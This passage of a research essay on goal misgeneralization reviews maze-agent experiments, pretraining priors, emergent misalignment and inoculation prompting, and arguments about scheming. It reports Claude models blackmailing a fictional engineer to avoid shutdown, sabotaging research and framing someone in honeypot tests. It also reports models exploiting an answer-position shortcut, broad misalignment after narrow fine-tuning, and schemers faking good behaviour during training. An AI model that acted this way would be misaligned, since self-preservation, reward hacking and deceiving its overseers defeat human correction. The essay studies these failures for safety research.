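Better evidence comes from cases where the learned policy earned less reward in training than it could have, as with the agent that overvalued shields in Shah and colleagues' grid world. Memorisation is also a problem for the strict view. A policy that stored the best route through each of the 100,000 training mazes would earn at least as much reward in training as any general strategy, and slightly more than one that sometimes took a wrong turn. An agent that can solve new mazes has not learned such a policy, so its bias must already have favoured general strategies over memorisation.

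The effect of enlarging the cheese region shows that reward still matters a great deal. But the evidence supports a trade-off in which a bias towards some policy can outweigh a small loss of reward. Designers therefore cannot assume that a proxy will disappear as soon as it stops earning full reward.

### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues next removed location as a clue by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which excluded cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. It seems to have preferred colour to shape.

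Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the images the agent received. The game shrinks each 512×512 picture to 64×64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When the objects were visible, they were one to four coloured pixels, which leaves very little shape to recognise.

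An agent with no preference, which went to whichever object it could see and otherwise chose at random, would have reached the gem about 65 per cent of the time under these conditions. The published figure of 89 per cent is well above that, so the trained agent probably did favour the gem, but the figure makes the preference look stronger than it was.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends, pure colours and objects large enough to see. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their random seed. They tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes. Because an agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20 per cent of the time, they treated a rate of 80 per cent for one object as a full preference.

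Of the first 100 agents trained on a yellow line, most had a strong preference for the yellow gem over a red line, as in the original study. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. An agent with a general preference for colour would have chosen the gem both times.

Their explanation starts from how the picture reaches the network, as three separate grids for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green. On a black background, the objects look like this:

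| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |

An agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green grid, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the green grid cannot see the red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour. An agent that relies on the red grid sees the red line exactly as it saw the training object, so if it goes to the line, it appears to prefer shape. Both agents could be following the same rule using different grids.

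To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and offered them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, though many had no strong preference. As the explanation predicts, those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, and this relationship accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between agents. The researchers suspect that most agents in the earlier runs relied on green because the colours of the textured backgrounds were unevenly spread across the three grids.

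Colour grids explain much of the behaviour but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, which is visible in only one grid, and then offered them a yellow line and a red gem. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the agents again split roughly evenly. These two objects differ only in shape in the red grid, so a choice between grids cannot fully account for the split, which the researchers leave unexplained.

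Of 512 agents trained on a white line with different seeds, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable. If 1 in 512 is the true rate, training 10 agents would give about a 2 per cent chance of seeing such a case.

Brown and Young report that, in their mazes, shape usually had more influence than colour on what agents pursued, which looks like the opposite of Langosco's result. They trained agents to reach an object with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Their main analysis covers 108 agents, of which 12 were trained on a single object and 96 on one object and then another. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 episodes per pair. Some of the 24 objects had colours or shapes that never served as training goals.

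The researchers first checked whether the agents' choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. This figure excludes nearly tied pairs and covers a larger set of about 298 agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Training did not require such consistency, but it is only modest evidence of a goal, because an agent that moved towards whatever most resembled its training object would also rank objects consistently.

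The preference for shape has exceptions. An agent trained on a red cross pursued crosses much more than red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond pursued red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds. Of all the features, the cross shape influenced the agents' choices most and the colour black least. The maze walls were black, so that colour did little to distinguish an object from its surroundings.

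Much of the conflict may therefore come from how easily the agents could extract each feature, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues called availability in their work on classifiers. Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16×16 pixels, while Langosco's agent saw a few coloured dots at most. Yellow also appears in two colour grids, whereas red and blue each appear in one. The networks and backgrounds differed too. No experiment has changed these things one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. But "agents prefer colour" and "agents prefer shape" are both too general, because each result comes from a particular network trained on particular pictures. The colour result also depends on which test object the researchers chose.

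### How earlier goals persist

The post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) suggests, as a guess, that agents pick the simplest goal that succeeds in training because simpler goals take up more of weight space. In one of its examples, an agent was rewarded for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. The agent first learned a simple policy of chopping whatever it could, then a more complex one that earned more by stopping when about six trees remained. A reader replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than how simple they are.

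Brown and Young provide evidence on the effect of training order, at least between stages. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds afterwards. The second stage contained no blue objects or diamonds, so it neither rewarded nor penalized the old preference. On average, their two-stage agents also kept their preferences from the first stage.

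When the two training objects shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already earn reward in the second stage by going to the red object, so it had less to gain from learning the new shape. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation. Reversing the order of the two objects could change the final preferences considerably, but they saw no strong effect when the objects shared no feature.

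They then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million weights of the network with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has.
2. Give the object a value *v* = φ · *Sw*. Here *w* holds the ten changing numbers, and the matrix *S* sets how strongly each feature drives learning and how far learning about one feature affects another.
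3. Take the probability that the agent reaches the training object as *P* = e^*v* / (1 + e^*v*), and adjust *w* in small steps to increase *P* + *cH*(*P*). *H* is the entropy of the outcome, which is largest when *P* is one half, so this term stops *v* from growing beyond 1/*c*.
4. If there is a second stage, start it from the *w* that the first stage produced.
5. Predict the agent's choice between two new objects from their values, with a third option of reaching neither.

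An outer loop adjusts *S*, *c* and the starting value of *w* until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible. This gives 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents.

The calculation is simple if we ignore links between features, start all values at zero and fully train each stage. Each stage then raises the training object's value to a fixed target and splits the increase between the object's colour and shape in proportion to their strengths. The fitted strengths are about 4.5 for red, 8.9 for cross and 3.5 for diamond. With a target of 100, the feature values are as follows.

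| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 34 | 66 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 56 | 0 | 44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 71 | 29 | 44 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 71 | 66 | 29 |

In the third row, red is already worth 56 when the second stage begins, so only 44 is left to gain. Cross gets two thirds of that and ends up at 29 instead of 66. Diamond keeps its 44 because nothing in the second stage changes it. Given a choice between a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent should choose the diamond, although it was trained most recently on a cross. An agent trained on the same two objects in the opposite order should choose the cross. If the two objects shared no feature, the order would make no difference in this simplified version, which agrees with what Brown and Young observed.

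The full method predicted the preferred object in about 88 per cent of clear-cut pairs, or 79 per cent excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The gap between predicted and observed probabilities, where zero is perfect, was 0.151 for the full method and 0.368 for random guessing. The lowest possible gap for any method that gives each object a single value per agent was 0.092. A version that considered only the last stage of training did much worse than the full method, at 0.204, so knowing an agent's latest objective is not enough to predict what it will pursue.

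They also fitted the method to agents trained in one stage and used it to predict the preferences of agents trained in two, with an error of 0.185, about half that of random guessing. This is a harder test than fitting agents of the same kind, and it suggests that the rules for how preferences form carry over from one stage to the next. The result covers only one type of network and one training algorithm in small mazes, with objects whose value is close to the sum of their features.

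The evidence that the order of training matters is weaker than the evidence that training history in general matters. A version of the method that treated both stages as simultaneous scored 0.153, almost the same as the full method, so order explains only a small part of the variation between agents. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that many similar training histories serve much the same purpose as multiple seeds. This is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents but less reassuring for comparisons between individual agents, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed could reverse an agent's preference.

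## How pretraining shapes what fine-tuning teaches a language model

The maze agents that Brown and Young trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage through the second. A language model's first stage, pretraining, is far longer. The model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. The pretraining prior is the behaviour and concepts that a model brings from pretraining, which affect what later training teaches it. Because the model learns this inductive bias from the pretraining text, designers can change the bias by changing the text.

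### Knowing a feature and preferring it

Training small transformers as language models made them more likely to learn the hierarchical rule for forming questions. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, asked whether pretraining on ordinary text has a similar effect on tasks a model learns later. They wrote 20 yes-or-no tasks in which a linguistic rule and a surface rule gave the same answer for every training sentence. In one task, every "yes" sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while every "no" sentence had neither. The test sentences had only one of these features, so a model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

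They pretrained 12 versions of a model called RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public version, which had been pretrained on roughly 30 billion. As a check, they fine-tuned every model on tasks that only one rule could solve. Most models passed, though two of the four linguistic features required about 100 million words of pretraining.

Models needed far more pretraining text to prefer linguistic features. On the ambiguous tasks, the 12 models pretrained on less data mostly learned the surface rule. Only the public RoBERTa showed a consistent preference for linguistic rules, and it still learned the surface rule much of the time.

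Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data with disambiguating examples. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to the linguistic rule between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched between 0.3 and 1 per cent, and those pretrained on a million never switched completely. In one task, the public RoBERTa needed only 10 disambiguating examples out of 10,000. Models with more pretraining therefore needed fewer disambiguating examples during fine-tuning.

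The comparison with the public model is harder to interpret than the others, because its pretraining text came from more kinds of sources and there was only one such model. The preference also depended on the pair of rules. Most models ignored sentence length even without disambiguating examples, but they relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case.

### When several policies earn the same reward

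Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model already produces at least occasionally, so the starting behaviour matters there too. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe this with a simple mathematical model. Suppose a language model answers each prompt by picking one of several fixed policies, and picks policy *i* with probability

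*w*ᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σ e^(ηⱼ)

Training can change only the numbers η. If policy *i* earns an average reward *r*ᵢ on the training tasks, the model as a whole earns *R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ. Gradient ascent on *R* changes each η at the rate

dηᵢ/d*t* = *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*)

A policy gains if it earns more than the current average, and it gains faster if the model already uses it often. Now take two policies, *i* and *j*, that both earn the highest reward available, *r*\*. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

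d(ηᵢ − ηⱼ)/d*t* = (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)(*r*\* − *R*)

If *i* starts out more likely than *j*, the right-hand side is positive as long as some worse policy keeps the average reward below *r*\*. The ratio *w*ᵢ/*w*ⱼ equals e^(ηᵢ − ηⱼ), so it keeps growing. Training therefore increases the lead of the top-scoring policy that started out more likely, even though both get the same reward.

For example, suppose a model starts with a 50 per cent chance of failing at the task, a 30 per cent chance of pursuing a proxy goal and a 20 per cent chance of pursuing the intended goal. Failing earns 0 and the other two earn 1. Solving the equations gives these values as training proceeds:

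| Average reward | Failing (%) | Proxy (%) | Intended (%) | Ratio of proxy to intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 0.778 | 22 | 50 | 27 | 1.8 |
| 0.945 | 5.5 | 69 | 26 | 2.7 |
| 0.987 | 1.3 | 80 | 19 | 4.3 |
| 0.998 | 0.2 | 90 | 10 | 9.3 |

The intended policy's share rises at first and then falls, while the reward rises throughout. The later changes are slow because the gradient shrinks along with the failing policy's share. Moving from the fourth row to the fifth takes several times as long as all the earlier steps combined, so stopping training early would avoid much of the effect.

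The effect also depends on the optimiser. Barzdukas and colleagues note that under natural gradient ascent, which measures each step by how much it changes the model's probabilities, η rises at the rate *r*ᵢ. Two policies with equal rewards then keep their original ratio, which is 1.5 in the example. A real language model also does not contain a fixed list of policies with one adjustable number each, and training can change the policies themselves.

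To see whether a language model could behave like this, Barzdukas and colleagues built one to do so. They labelled copies of multiple-choice science questions "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on the answers of two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model introduced itself as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

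Next, they applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on those labelled B, although the questions were the same. Training on questions labelled B led the model to answer as Bob instead. The model had kept its ability to answer, since its accuracy on A ended close to Gemma's original 0.65.

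They designed the experiment to produce this failure, so it shows that such failures are possible but not how often they occur. It also doesn't test the claim about ties, because Alice earned more than Bob on the training questions. The size of the gain depends partly on a measurement choice. In these tests, the model always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at random in a preliminary run, its accuracy on A doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, as expected from the change in Alice's share.

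Another of their experiments does contain a tie. They labelled questions with years and fine-tuned a model on transcripts from three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused anything later. The policies supplied 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the transcripts respectively. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 rewards the 2025 and 2026 policies equally. After this training, the model used the 2025 policy 81 per cent of the time, at least four times as often as the 2026 policy, compared with three times as often in the transcripts. This agrees with the mathematics, but the experiment tested only one tie in an artificial model.

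In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) studied ordinary pretrained models without installing any policies first. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the right answer at option A in training, so solving the problem and simply choosing A would earn the same rewards. On test questions with shuffled options, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 chose A about 99 per cent of the time and got about 26 per cent right. The same model trained with shuffled options got about 67 per cent right.

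Larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate under the same training. One likely reason is that solving the problem earns a reward only when the arithmetic is right, so a weak model gets more reward by always choosing A, while a strong model gets nearly the same reward either way and already tends to solve the problem. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B, which reached 82 per cent with shuffled training, fell to 31 per cent with the shortcut. Mishra and colleagues used three random seeds and tested one very strong shortcut, and a weaker one might affect different models.

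### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained language models to write code with security flaws. The resulting models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, and some promoted anti-human views. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It differs from goal misgeneralization as defined earlier because the training examples showed bad behaviour. But as with goal misgeneralization, the examples fit more than one rule, in this case both "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general".

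Other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice, have similar effects. The examples need not be harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in *Inoculation Prompting* by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training it to express popular tastes did not have this effect.

Training differently on the same data might find a solution that keeps the bad behaviour narrow. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by varying the learning schedule, which sets how the learning rate rises and falls during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using smoothly falling rates in some runs and repeated cycles in others. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training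 loss and a better alignment score than the other.

The largest difference Zhang and colleagues found was about 2 points out of 100 on 320 questions that invite harmful answers, and about 4 points on 200 everyday questions. Larger differences appeared only in smaller sets of questions, where chance matters more. In general, the better a run fitted the financial advice, the worse it behaved elsewhere. They suggest that the runs may all have reached the same kind of solution, or different solutions that all generalize badly. They varied the schedule for one model and one dataset, so another optimiser or training objective might still find a better solution.

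They also tested whether the model's state before the narrow fine-tuning predicted the outcome. For each test question, they recorded the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing the question. A statistical model based on these activations explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in alignment scores between questions after fine-tuning. This worked for both the pretrained and instruction-tuned models.

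Some of that success may simply reflect that certain questions invite harmful answers more than others, and that activations contain information about a question's topic. The prior also cannot explain everything, since the same model misbehaved on different questions when fine-tuned on different narrow datasets.

### Personas learned from text

One explanation for these results is that a model learns to imitate the many kinds of people and characters in pretraining text by predicting what they would write. Fine-tuning would then make some of these personas more likely and others less so, much as reinforcement learning did with Alice and Bob. Training on insecure code would make a malicious persona more likely, so the model would answer other questions in that persona too. Marks, Lindsey and Olah published a version called the persona selection model in 2026, and Andreas and others had proposed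 related ideas by 2022.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how this could work. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that before fine-tuning a generally malicious persona is 1,000 times less likely than a helpful one. Suppose that a persona that is helpful except when writing code is 100,000 times less likely than the helpful one, because the pretraining text contains few such characters. Suppose also that each piece of insecure code is ten times as probable under either of these two personas as under the helpful one.

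Six such examples multiply the odds of both the malicious and the narrow persona, relative to the helpful one, by a million. The malicious persona is now 1,000 times as likely as the helpful one and still 100 times as likely as the narrow one. More insecure code would not change this last ratio, because the code is equally probable under both personas. If each friendly answer in an ordinary conversation is ten times as probable under the narrow persona as under the malicious one, four of them would make the narrow persona 100 times as likely as the malicious one.

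These conversations are disambiguating examples, and adding them seems to help in practice. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared four safeguards that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models. One penalised changes in the model's output probabilities, another penalised changes in its internal features, and a third added an "evil persona" signal to the activations during training. The fourth, mixing in general instruction data, gave the best results overall when the researchers chose examples by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them. This method favours examples that distinguish the two models, which is consistent with the calculation.

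### Inoculation prompting

Designers can also change how a model generalizes from examples without changing the answers in them. In a method they call inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues add an instruction to each training example to produce the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when they test the model.

Their simplest demonstration used mathematics questions with correct answers, all in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals even for unrelated requests. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model almost never used Spanish in the tests but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect.

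The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. The model can already speak Spanish when told to, so training puts little pressure on it to speak Spanish in every context. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the designers choose which trait receives little gradient.

Tan and colleagues applied the same method to emergent misalignment, using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in three settings: insecure code, unpopular tastes and exploiting flawed rewards. Broad misalignment fell substantially in all three, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a similar-looking instruction that did not mention any flaw in the code had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

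The researchers also tested whether an instruction could use something the model had only recently learned. They first taught a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. They then trained it on capitalised Spanish. Including the instruction "You are Bob" kept Spanish from becoming a general habit about as well as an instruction that named the language. "You are Alice" was much less effective at preventing a habit of writing in capitals, and they do not know why.

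Inoculation prompting supplies information about which trait the designers want, so they must already have noticed the unwanted one. Inoculated models also still misbehaved under some other instructions, including one that merely described the model as a writer of code. These experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, but Azarbal and colleagues report that a related method reduces specification gaming in reinforcement learning.

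### Changing what a model expects of AI systems

Pretraining text includes a great deal about AI, much of it about machines that turn against people. If this leads a model to expect AI systems to behave badly, designers could try to change that expectation by changing the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later fine-tuning weakened both effects but did not remove them.

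The researchers deliberately varied the pretraining text, so this is direct evidence that pretraining can affect a model's behavior. They call the effect self-fulfilling misalignment or self-fulfilling alignment, depending on its direction. But the models are small by current standards, and a score on test questions does not show what goal, if any, a model would pursue over a long task.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports related experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In earlier tests, Claude 4 and other companies' models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic considered three possible explanations. Its training might have rewarded such behaviour directly, the behaviour might have spread from other parts of the training, or the safety training might not have covered such situations. In the last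 case, the model would fall back on its pretraining prior and continue the scenario as a dramatic story about an AI.

Kutasov and colleagues now think this last explanation is largely right. In one test scenario, the model misbehaved more when they gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests the safety training had attached partly to the character called Claude. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so the name explains only part of the problem.

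They tried several kinds of additional training and tested the model with honeypots, which are scenarios that give it a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three honeypots that involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Misaligned behaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| About 10,000 demonstrations of refusing similar honeypots | 15 |
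| Similar demonstrations with more explicit ethical reasoning | about 3 |
| The same kind of data, nearly three times as much | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1 |

The first two kinds of demonstration both show the right action. To produce the second, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about values such as honesty and transparency while it wrote its answers, then removed the instructions before training. These answers were more likely to discuss why the unethical option was wrong. "Reasoning" here means the explanation in the answer, because the models did not produce separate hidden reasoning.

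The advice data differed considerably from the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model took no action itself. It also needed only 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 85 million for the largest set of demonstrations. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Claude normally revised each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants the model to have. Without that revision, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent.

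Training close to the tests reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots but not on Anthropic's broader, held-out audits. The advice data did improve the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had also trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such honeypot training. As with disambiguating examples in image classifiers, the data resolved only the conflict they covered.

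The experiments closest to those of Tice and colleagues used documents instead of conversations. The researchers continued training a pretrained model on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. After ordinary fine-tuning for conversation, these models blackmailed in 19 per cent of tests, compared with 65 per cent without the documents. These figures cover only blackmail and come from a different training procedure, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

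Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none described blackmail or the other test situations. The narration explained why the AI character acted as it did. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the improvement from constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. This is encouraging, but the training rewards also favoured good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training encouraged that.

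### What Anthropic's own tests can show

Anthropic trained the models, designed most of the tests and chose which results to develop further. This matters less when comparing two datasets that differ only in whether Claude revised the answers, because a weakness in the test affects both results. A gap between about 1 and 19 per cent is therefore still good evidence that revision matters on those honeypots. The absolute rates are less reliable because they depend on which scenarios the researchers included and how they judged the answers.

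The researchers also tried many versions of the data and kept those that did well. Some versions do well partly by chance, so the best score is probably slightly too favourable. Held-out audits reduce this problem because they contain situations that the researchers did not use to build the data. But the audits are also Anthropic's, and they cover a limited set of failures.

Knowledge of the tests can also distort results. The models in the main experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so they could not have learned about them from the web. They might still recognise that a scenario is artificial, and Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use. A model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only when it recognises a test would both score zero, so the tests cannot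 distinguish these two policies, just as the original CoinRun levels could not distinguish pursuing the coin from pursuing the wall.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Claude Opus 4.5's 0 per cent blackmail rate reflects the current tests and does not guarantee safety in all situations, and that the methods may work differently in other companies' models. Independent tests can check how released models behave, but isolating the cause requires retraining a model with and without the relevant data.

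### Doubts about the persona account

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona account may describe a high-level correlation without explaining the mechanism. A shift towards a "toxic personality" might only mean that the model now gives higher probabilities to harmful words it learned in pretraining. They point to several rival explanations. Fine-tuning might overwrite some of the earlier safety training, a process called catastrophic forgetting. Minegishi and colleagues argue that training examples push the model along an internal direction that many harmful responses share. Orgad and colleagues argue that fine-tuning releases harmful capabilities that safety training had compressed into a small part of the network.

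Forgetting explains one of their own results better than a malicious persona does. They fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a public question-and-answer site. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, although they give little reason to infer bad intentions. The most downvoted answers caused more, so the content of the training data still mattered.

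Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation either. If fine-tuning only removed the safety training, the model should return to something like its pretrained behaviour. But on most of the larger question sets, the fine-tuned models' scores differed significantly from the pretrained model's, and the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 on average.

Inoculation prompting provides some support for the persona explanation. Asking for malice during training reduced the misalignment that came from training on unpopular musical and artistic tastes, which makes sense if the model had treated those tastes as signs of a bad character. It is harder to see why asking for malice would prevent forgetting. But a result from Kutasov and colleagues complicates the idea that training selects a single character. Models trained on the constitution answered questions about what Claude believes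 differently from questions about what they themselves believe, and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

A more practical difficulty is that researchers can attribute almost any behaviour to some persona after the fact. To predict a result, they would need to know in advance how likely each persona was and how well it fitted the training data. The calculation above assumed those numbers.

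Behaviour that looks like bad character can also have a simpler cause. Mishra and colleagues asked the small Qwen model that had learned to choose option A whether it would rather earn money by killing people or through honest work. It chose killing in 84 per cent of samples when killing was option A, and in none when the two options were swapped.

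## Whether the intended goal would be the simpler one for a capable system

The agents in CoinRun had no concept of what their designers wanted. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text about honesty, helpfulness and people's wishes, so further training might only have to connect its behaviour to concepts it has already learned. But its training text also covers AI training, evaluation and shutdown, and what it learns about them makes new proxy goals possible. Some researchers therefore expect a capable system to end up with a proxy, while others think the intended goal could be among the easiest for it to learn. They disagree mainly about which goals are simple for such a system.

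### The argument from the number of goals

The best-known pessimistic argument concerns deceptive alignment, also called scheming. A scheming model has a different goal that it wants to pursue later, and it behaves well in training because it expects this to keep training from changing that goal. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a 2022 talk to AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough to remove simple proxies like the one in CoinRun. A model can then do well only if it fully understands what the designers want. But a schemer understands this too, and until training ends it behaves exactly like a model with the intended goal. The training data therefore cannot distinguish the two, and inductive bias determines which one training produces.

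Joe Carlsmith set out a counting version of the argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. Simplified, it runs as follows:

1. A model that understands its training and has almost any ambitious long-term goal has a reason to behave as intended until it can act freely.
2. A model that earns high reward for some other reason needs a fairly specific goal, such as the intended goal, a close proxy for it, or reward itself.
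3. So most of the possible models that earn high reward are schemers.
4. Without some reason to expect otherwise, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step of the argument. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone may still eat Mexican food because they prefer it. Even a huge numerical advantage might not be hard to overcome. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, and each training step can halve the set of candidates. A hundred steps would then cancel the advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith made these numbers up, and the halving helps only if something in training favours the other goals.

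He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument, which holds that so many goals could lead to scheming that we should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) includes a similar condition in its general version of the argument, which applies only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome.

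### The argument from the simplicity of goals

Hubinger's simplicity argument also compares the simplest goal of each kind. He pictures a model as having three parts: knowledge of the world, a procedure for planning, and an objective. Any model that does well needs roughly the same knowledge and planning ability, so the difference in description length comes from the objective. An aligned model's objective must specify the intended goal, or a reliable way to find out what it is, and this requires a longer description when the intended goal is complicated. A schemer's objective can be as short as "gold coins, in the long term", because the schemer can work out from its knowledge how to behave in training. If the intended goal is complicated enough, the schemer has the shorter description.

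The argument also requires a rule for converting description length into probability. Under a description-length prior, each extra bit halves a goal's probability, so a goal that takes three more bits to describe than its rival is one-eighth as likely a priori.

With this rule, the counting and simplicity arguments can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits, and there are 1,024 scheming goals that take 33 bits each. Counting alone gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of scheming, but each scheming goal is 8,192 times less likely than the intended one, so the prior favours the intended goal by 8 to 1. Adding a single scheming goal that takes 17 bits, which is 64 times as likely as the other 1,024 combined, changes the odds to slightly more than 8 to 1 in favour of scheming.

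Hubinger describes designers as some number of bits "underwater". A modest change to training might be enough to make up 10 bits, but 10,000 might require fundamentally different training methods. He says the number is unknown.

Scheming also takes extra computation, because a schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and check whether it can now act freely. A bias towards fast computation would therefore count against scheming. Hubinger doubts that this bias will help much, because networks just large enough to fit their training data can generalize especially badly. He concludes that selecting for speed would make models uncompetitive. This evidence is indirect, since a smaller network can store less as well as compute less.

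Carlsmith gives more weight to the loss of speed. If people monitor a model closely and set traps for it, it has to put effort into telling real opportunities from false ones, which leaves less for the tasks that earn reward. The loss would be smaller for a model much more capable than its overseers.

### Counting functions or counting weights

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) apply the counting argument to ordinary learning, where we know the outcome. They consider a network trained on 992 problems in four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. If every function that fits the training data were equally likely, the network would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 tries, but networks trained on this task do generalize.

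Networks can represent the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that had near-perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new examples. The weights of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds. Something therefore makes ordinary training avoid them. Belrose and Pope attribute the counting argument's mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability. Its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

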